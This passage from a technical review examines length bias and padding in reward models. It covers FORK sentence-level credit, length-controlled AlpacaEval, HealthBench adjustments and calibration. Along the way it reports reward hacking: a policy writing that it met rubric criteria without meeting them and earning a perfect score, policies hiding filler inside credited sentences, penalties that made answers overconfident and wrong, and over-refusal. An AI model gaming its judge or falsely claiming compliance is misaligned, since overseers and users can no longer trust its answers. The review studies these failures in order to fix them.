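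A much simpler reward came close to FORK on win rate. The judge compared each answer with the untrained model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together, and the policy earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The resulting answers were almost as short as FORK's, but their coverage was 5 points lower. The high win rate is unsurprising, since the policy was trained to win almost the same comparison that the evaluation used.

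The results in science were less dramatic, perhaps because the ordinary reward had caused less padding in the first place.

| Reward (science) | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Coverage points per 1,000 characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2,673 | 27.3% | 10.2 | – |
| Coverage | 4,453 | 31.4% | 7.1 | 38.6% |
| Coverage, two added items | 4,128 | 31.8% | 7.7 | 42.5% |
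| FORK (β = 1.25) | 3,038 | 30.4% | 10.0 | 61.5% |

The two added items again shortened answers by only 7%. In one example, the unnecessary text introduced an error. The model trained on coverage correctly calculated the work done by a force field as 2π, then added a "verification" step that wrongly described the field as conservative, which would make the work zero. It still kept 2π as its answer. The FORK-trained model stopped after the calculation.

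FORK also did well on questions from other sources. On HealthBench, its win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary reward, and its coverage was slightly lower (25.2% against 25.9%). On ResearchQA, a set of questions about published research, its win rate was 67.1%, compared with 16.1%, but the coverage gap was larger (58.9% against 64.4%).

### Whether judges can recognise unnecessary text

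Ryu and colleagues tested five candidates for training judge on 40 of the untrained model's medical answers, comparing each candidate's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The correlations for whether a sentence was necessary ranged from 0.35 to 0.58. If about half of the sentences are necessary and errors are equally common in both directions, the candidates' verdicts would match the majority on roughly 67% to 79% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

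The candidates agreed with the stronger models much more closely about which of two whole answers was better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85. Necessity is probably harder to judge because the judge has to know what the rest of the answer contains and what the reader needs. The chosen judge had a correlation of 0.53 on necessity and 0.70 on factual correctness.

Random mistakes of this kind have a limited effect when the judge rates every sentence, because many of them cancel out. At 77% agreement, a true difference of 20 points between two answers' shares of necessary sentences would shrink to about 11 points on average, but the better answer would still usually score higher. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce filler that the judge misses.

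FORK's credit system is meant to reduce reliance on direct verdicts about whether sentences are necessary. To test it, the researchers removed sentences from 40 untrained answers (723 sentences in total), starting with those labelled unnecessary, and measured coverage as they went. With FORK's labels, coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When the judge had labelled the sentences directly, coverage fell gradually from the start.

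This is good evidence that FORK finds sentences that aren't needed to meet the rubric, but weaker evidence about what readers need. FORK gives credit only to sentences that help meet a criterion, so removing the others should leave coverage unchanged almost by definition. A sentence that clears up a likely misunderstanding could be very useful to readers and still make no difference in this test. *ConCISE* (2025) uses a related idea to measure conciseness without a rubric or reference answer, by having a language model summarise the answer and remove words from it.

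Less evidence exists on whether judges and people agree about filler. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated the verbosity of the same 300 answers. Agreement between people and models on single answers was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. It improved when the ratings were averaged for each model, but a policy in training is scored on single answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with human experts only on criteria with positive weights, so their check gives little evidence about how well judges spot faults such as padding.

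Some judges give credit to text with almost no content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a policy to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it on science rubrics. The policy increasingly claimed to have met the requirements instead of meeting them. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer a perfect score.

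By step 600 of that run, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The average score for the whole run fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could evidently recognise much of the empty text when told what to look for. An anti-filler item might have the same weakness if the judge is careless, because a policy could learn to write that its answer is concise.

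### Ways to keep filler under FORK

FORK counts sentences rather than words, so a policy can hide filler inside necessary sentences. Suppose an answer has ten necessary sentences and ten useless ones, all true, giving it a precision of 0.5. If the policy joins each useless sentence to a necessary one with "and", the answer has ten sentences that all pass, and precision rises to 1 even though no words were cut. If coverage is 0.5, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

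One error fails the whole sentence, which limits this trick, but mainly for doubtful claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, a sentence with one claim passes 95% of the time and a sentence with four passes 81% of the time. Safe generalities are almost never wrong, so they are the easiest filler to attach. The model that splits the answer may also separate out some of this filler, since one of the prompts allows a unit to be a clause or a sentence.

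The paper doesn't report sentence lengths, but some of its results fit this concern. In one version of the direct test of necessity and correctness, Ryu and colleagues split answers at line breaks instead of by sentence. A line can hold several sentences, so it has more room for filler. Answers averaged 5,775 characters when split by line, compared with 4,312 when split by sentence. This is only one comparison, and line breaks also divided the text inconsistently.

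The FORK-trained model's answer about allergies and coughing contains a 69-word sentence. It advises seeing a healthcare provider, which probably deserves credit, but it also suggests allergy testing again and lists three kinds of medicine the answer has already covered. It then recommends a humidifier, although an earlier sentence recommends dehumidifiers. One example can't show that FORK caused this, but a reward based on shorter units would have made the extra material easier to penalise.

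Greetings and sign-offs are another gap, because FORK discards them before it counts sentences, so they neither raise nor lower the score. They don't help with coverage either, so the policy has little incentive to add more of them.

### When the rubric is wrong about what readers need

FORK treats any sentence that earns no credit under the rubric as unnecessary, even if it contains a warning that the rubric's writer forgot. The ordinary coverage reward ignores such a sentence, but FORK penalises it. The policy could therefore learn to leave out useful explanations and cautions, especially when the rubric is short or a model wrote it from a single reference answer. That doesn't seem to have happened with safety advice in general, since GPT-5.4's average rating for safety rose from 5.46 before training to 6.06 with FORK.

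The opposite problem is a rubric that requires too much. With the rubric about nursemaid's elbow, the two-sentence answer scored 0.31 under the ordinary reward, while an answer that meets every criterion scores 1. If all the sentences in both answers pass, they score 0.48 and 1 under FORK. The gap is smaller, but the long answer still scores much higher, because a sentence about anatomy counts as necessary if the rubric requires it.

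FORK also ignores the weights when it assigns credit. A low-weight criterion adds little to coverage, but the sentences that meet it share as much credit as those that meet the most important criterion. Optional details can therefore keep a sentence from being counted as filler. Ryu and colleagues didn't test a version that makes credit proportional to weight.

### How much the win rates depend on the judge

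GPT-5.4 supplied the coverage, precision and win rates in these experiments, and no people rated the answers. For the win rates, GPT-5.4 used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, which suit a method that removes filler and errors. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical comparison with a different set of instructions. The answers came from the same trained models.

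| Reward | Average length (characters) | Win rate, original instructions | Win rate, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK (β = 1) | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| Two tests applied to every sentence | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| Question-specific rules, written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| Question-specific rules, rewritten at every step | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |

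FORK did well both times, but its lead over the simpler test of every sentence shrank from 24 points to almost nothing. The rules written before training went from losing four comparisons in five to winning nearly nine in ten, with answers almost three times as long as the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 evidently penalised length much less under the second set of instructions.

The researchers left the ordinary coverage reward and the two added items out of this second comparison because both did so badly in the first. The other results changed so much between the two comparisons that the win rates of 3.1% and 4.3% for these two might also have been far higher in the second. The lengths don't depend on the judge's instructions, so they are firmer evidence that the added items did little to stop padding and that scoring each sentence did much more.

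## Length penalties and length-adjusted scores

FORK discourages filler without counting words. Many developers instead correct for length directly, either by adjusting published scores or by changing the reward during training. The formulas can look almost identical, but a flawed score adjustment puts some models in the wrong order without changing their answers, which are already written. A flawed reward changes what the policy learns to write, because training favours any answers the reward overrates.

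### Adjusting a ranking

AlpacaEval's designers didn't originally control for length, because people had shown similar preferences in the data they analysed. Developers then found that they could climb the leaderboard with wordier answers. In response, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

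P(model preferred to baseline) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + q)

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the question. In the middle term, which covers length, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, further words make almost no difference once an answer is much longer than the baseline's.

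The length-controlled win rate is the win rate averaged over all the questions with the middle term set to zero. For example, if m and q are 0, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the ordinary win rate is 68% and the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

They tested the method by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The table shows win rates rounded to whole numbers.

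| Model | Ordinary win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23%, 50%, 64% | 42%, 50%, 52% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9%, 16%, 23% | 22%, 30%, 34% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9%, 16%, 24% | 18%, 25%, 30% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14%, 18%, 25% | 23%, 24%, 23% |

The adjustment removes most of what GPT-4 Turbo gained from the request for detail, but Claude 2.1 still gains 5 points. Either the detailed answers were better or the correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

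The first evidence that the adjustment makes rankings more accurate came from a comparison with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an Arena ranking from August 2024 that covered more models, and the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. It rose much more, from 0.917 to 0.969, against a version of the Arena ranking that also removes the effect of length. So the adjustment removes an effect of length, but it does less to improve agreement with people's actual votes.

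The regression also doesn't separate useful extra content from padding, and neither do comparisons against length-matched references. A developer could exploit the regression by truncating a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The model's failures would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

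### A deduction per character on HealthBench

Rubric benchmarks have a similar problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The formula is

adjusted score = score − p × (characters − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI found p by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores changed with length. The value is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset, 1.47 for a version aimed at clinicians, and 0.20 for the criteria that physicians agreed on. The last value may be low because extra text rarely helps with the most important criteria, or because the four models in the comparison already score about 95 out of 100 there and have little left to gain.

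| Model | Average length (characters) | HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 Instant from second place to first and closes a gap of almost 3 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3.

A linear penalty is reasonable for models whose answers have similar lengths, but not for very long answers. The policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote about 11,700 characters and scored 32.1. Deducting 2.99 points per 500 characters would lower its score by 58 points, to −26. Its score had risen by only about 0.3 points for each 500 characters that training added, so the penalty would deduct far more than the policy had gained as its answers grew longer.

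The same formula would also be dangerous as a training reward. Taken literally, it gives an empty answer a 15.7-point bonus on the hard subset, where GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is 20.2. A policy that struggled with those questions could earn most of that score by writing nothing. This hardly matters when ranking finished assistants, because none of them submits empty answers.

### A price for each token

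The simplest correction to a training reward subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

reward = r − λn/100

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a passage raises the reward only if it raises r by more than λ/100 per token. With λ = 4, a 50-token passage must raise r by more than 2 points.

The right value of λ therefore depends on the scale of r, which differs between reward models. Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty, 0.001 per character, to eight reward models that clearly favoured long answers. They measured how much each model's verdicts changed when an assistant switched between concise and verbose answers. The penalty roughly halved the change for one reward model, from 24.4% to 12.1%, but left it at 37.8% for another.

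In GRPO, if all the answers in a group have the same r, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a weak penalty favours short answers as much as a strong one. Such ties are rare with a reward model's finely graded scores but common when a judge marks answers right or wrong. When every answer in a group is wrong, a flat penalty trains the policy to give shorter wrong answers.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

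Huang and colleagues also proposed a more flexible correction, which they call calibration. They take a large batch of answers scored by a reward model, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. It requires no retraining of the reward model, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. It raised the RewardBench accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points.

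They then trained models using the original scores, the flat penalty and calibration, and compared the results. The policy generated five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction for direct preference optimization. The table gives the results for one of their two reward models.

| Policy and scores used | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | Average on eight other benchmarks |
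|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Flat penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original scores | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Flat penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| Calibrated scores | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

Both corrections prevented most or all of the growth in length and raised the win rate, and the flat penalty achieved most of the benefit. All the trained policies did worse on the other benchmarks than they had before training, but the corrections made the decline smaller.

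Calibration fits its curve to answers to different questions, a weakness that these averages can hide. Suppose a reward model gives 100-token answers to simple questions a score of 1 and 300-token answers to complex questions a score of 3, but its scores don't depend on length among answers to the same question. The fitted curve rises by 1 point per 100 tokens. Subtracting it would create a new bias, because the shorter of two equally good answers to the same question would always score higher.

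Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they tested calibration on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a question. On general prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all the answers were pooled. But among answers to the same question, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. On mathematics problems, calibration left them favouring longer ones.

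The effects on the chosen answers were small and mixed. Their length-controlled win rates against the answers picked by the uncorrected reward models ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. One reward model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

An alternative from Fein and colleagues did better in this test. It compares long and short answers to the same question, finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes them, and removes it. On the general prompts, this weakened the link between score and length among answers to the same question for all five reward models. Four of them picked better answers, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent comparison.

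### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Developers can also build the correction into the reward model. In ODIN, a 2024 design, the reward model has two outputs. Developers train one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discard the length output before using the reward model to train the policy.

ODIN's measure of correlation assumes a straight-line relationship between length and score. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone, so the relationship can take any shape. They then train the reward model to rank answers as people do while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The fitted curve climbs steeply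 for short answers, flattens for longer ones and sometimes dips at the end, so a fixed penalty per token would subtract more from long answers' scores than their length had added.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, the corrected reward model led to shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven reported comparisons. Its agreement with people changed by less than a point overall, but it became less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and more accurate on the rest. Zhao and colleagues don't consider the drop in accuracy a real loss, since a model could get all of those pairs right by always picking the longer answer, without understanding them.

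### What uniform suppression costs

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, think that some of this loss is real. People who ask for a simple explanation of a topic may want a long answer, they argue, while people who ask what gives garlic its spice want a short one. A correction that suppresses length equally for both questions will be wrong about one of them. Their reward model therefore has a third output that reads only the question and decides how much length should count:

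reward = quality score + w(question) × length score

They compared it on the WebGPT dataset with ODIN and with balancing the training data so that it no longer favours longer answers. They then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model, and GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people preferred the longer answer | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer | Policy's average length (tokens) | Policy's wins and losses |
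|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. The error rates imply that such pairs make up roughly 60% of the test set, so always picking the longer answer would have been about as accurate as either correction. The policies show a similar problem. On questions from those pairs, the policy trained with balanced data lost 56% of its comparisons and won 20%, while the adaptive one lost 30% and won 40%.

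Bu and colleagues call these groups length-sensitive and length-neutral queries, but they count a query as length-sensitive if the preferred answer in its pair was longer, regardless of what the query asks for. People may have preferred the longer answer only because the shorter one was wrong. The results show that uniform corrections discard information that helps predict people's choices, but not how many of those people wanted length for its own sake.

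The adaptive version's advantage over the ordinary reward model is also inconsistent. In tests with two other datasets and two other base models, it was more accurate than both uniform corrections every time, but less accurate than the ordinary reward model in three of four cases. GPT-4o may also be biased toward longer answers, which would disadvantage the policy that wrote only 125 tokens.

### A penalty that made answers less accurate

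A correction can shorten answers and still cause harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO and the flat penalty described above. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the answers. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general set of instructions, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens.

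They then tested the policies on two sets of factual questions. MMLU is multiple choice, and the model replies with a single letter. TriviaQA has no options, so the model gives its own answer and the probability that it is correct. The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the main changes occur.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
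|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |

With a length penalty of λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than with λ = 0, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower and stated confidence was 4 points higher. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline in accuracy. With λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear.

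Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. The penalty reduces the reward for length, so training exploits another feature that the reward model scores highly. They suggest that the feature here is confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedging adds words, so cutting hedges both raises the reward model's score and reduces the length penalty.

The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and about four fifths of the increase came from the fall in accuracy. Removing hedges wouldn't obviously make a model less accurate. Perhaps the policy learned to answer before reasoning, which would lower accuracy on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, where it gives only a letter anyway. They also didn't check whether the penalised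 policies declined to answer more often.

A separate test of sycophancy, which measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, showed no clear trend.

### Why a fixed test set can't detect the substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that scores no longer rise with length and that the model still picks the better answers. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the correction will work in training, where the reward model scores different answers written by the policy.

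Suppose a reward model favours both length and a confident tone, and a developer removes the preference for length. The correction looks perfect on a fixed test set. The developer then trains two policies with the corrected model. The first hardly ever varies its tone, so it can raise its score only by improving the content. The second often writes both hedged and confident versions of the same answer, and training reinforces the confident ones. The test result was the same for both policies because the test set contains neither policy's answers.

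Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the fixed test measures. They keep the reward, the correction and the test answers the same and change only the starting model. Depending on that model, the correction can bring a real improvement, move the problem to another feature, or make answers worse without moving the problem. Adding more test answers or knowing the true quality of every one doesn't help.

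To tell these outcomes apart, a developer needs answers from policies trained with and without the correction, or at least answers that each version of the reward model picks from a large sample. They then have to measure quality and the other features that might have changed. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more starting models. Even then, a policy could exploit a feature that nobody measured.

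Their survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests rather than the original papers. Another 12 reported better answers after the correction but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining 13 either didn't measure answer quality after training or didn't isolate the effect of the correction. This is a strict standard, and many of these corrections may work well. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, so none had looked for the side effect found in the GRPO experiment.

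### How far the 3-billion-parameter result carries

The size of the drop on TriviaQA probably doesn't carry over to other models. It was measured with one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the confidence interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the four seeds differed considerably. The training updated small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. The 256-token limit also left the answers little room for padding before the penalty began, whereas a model that normally writes 1,000 tokens might have plenty of filler to remove before it loses anything useful.

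The general risk arises with a policy of any size whenever the reward model has some other preference that the policy can exploit, and a more capable policy may be better at finding one. Lamparth and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained with the same kind of penalty. They became too cautious and refused too many requests, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. This evidence is weaker because the study described the refusals but didn't compare them with an unpenalised policy's. But if both results hold, a developer can't predict from the 3-billion-parameter model which fault a length penalty will produce.

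### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A natural safeguard is to give credit for brevity only to correct answers. The density reward for reasoning traces in *InfoDensity* already works this way, since a wrong answer earns nothing. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, apply the idea to much larger models. Their method multiplies two terms:

reward = accuracy × length term

Accuracy is 1 or 0. To set the length term, they take the correct answers in each GRPO group and find their median length, b. A correct answer with n tokens gets

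min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8) if n is less than b, and 0 otherwise

Hard questions need longer solutions, so their limit is automatically higher, and the limit tightens as the policy learns to be brief.

Under this formula, a correct answer gets the full reward up to about 87% of the median length. The reward then falls to 0.8 just below the median and drops to 0 at the median, so a correct answer of median length or more gets the same reward as a wrong one. If only one of a group's ten answers is correct, its length is the median, so it gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. The method is therefore least able to teach the policy to solve the problems it most often gets wrong.

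Zheng and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 6,500 difficult mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 23,065 | 12,447 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 35 billion | 16,863 | 9,698 | 86.2% | 85.5% |
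| 122 billion | 13,880 | 11,187 | 88.2% | 88.1% |

A few losses were larger than the averages. The 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 86.5% on one set of competition problems, while its score for following instructions rose. ThinkPrune, a rival method that shortens reasoning over several rounds, cut tokens by 64% and 72% on the two smaller models but lowered their accuracy by 7 and 10 points.

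These models started with very long reasoning, much of it evidently unnecessary. The training was brief, and the best balance between length and accuracy came after about 16 to 24 steps. The tasks also have answers that a program can check. An open question such as how to treat a fever has no single correct answer, so a judge would have to decide whether the answer passes, and the policy could exploit that judge's mistakes. A yes-or-no gate for correctness would also pass a short, correct answer that left out a useful caution.

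The AlpacaEval and TriviaQA results don't settle whether simply asking a model to be brief makes it wrong more often. In the AlpacaEval tests, a prompt for concise answers lowered GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 8 points after the adjustment for length, even though the prompt included the phrase "all the necessary information". The judge may have been reacting to missing detail, so the drop isn't evidence that the shorter answers contained more errors. The TriviaQA result does show more errors, but that model had been trained for hundreds of steps under a length penalty. A direct test would give the same model the same factual questions with and without a request for brevity, and count errors separately from omissions.
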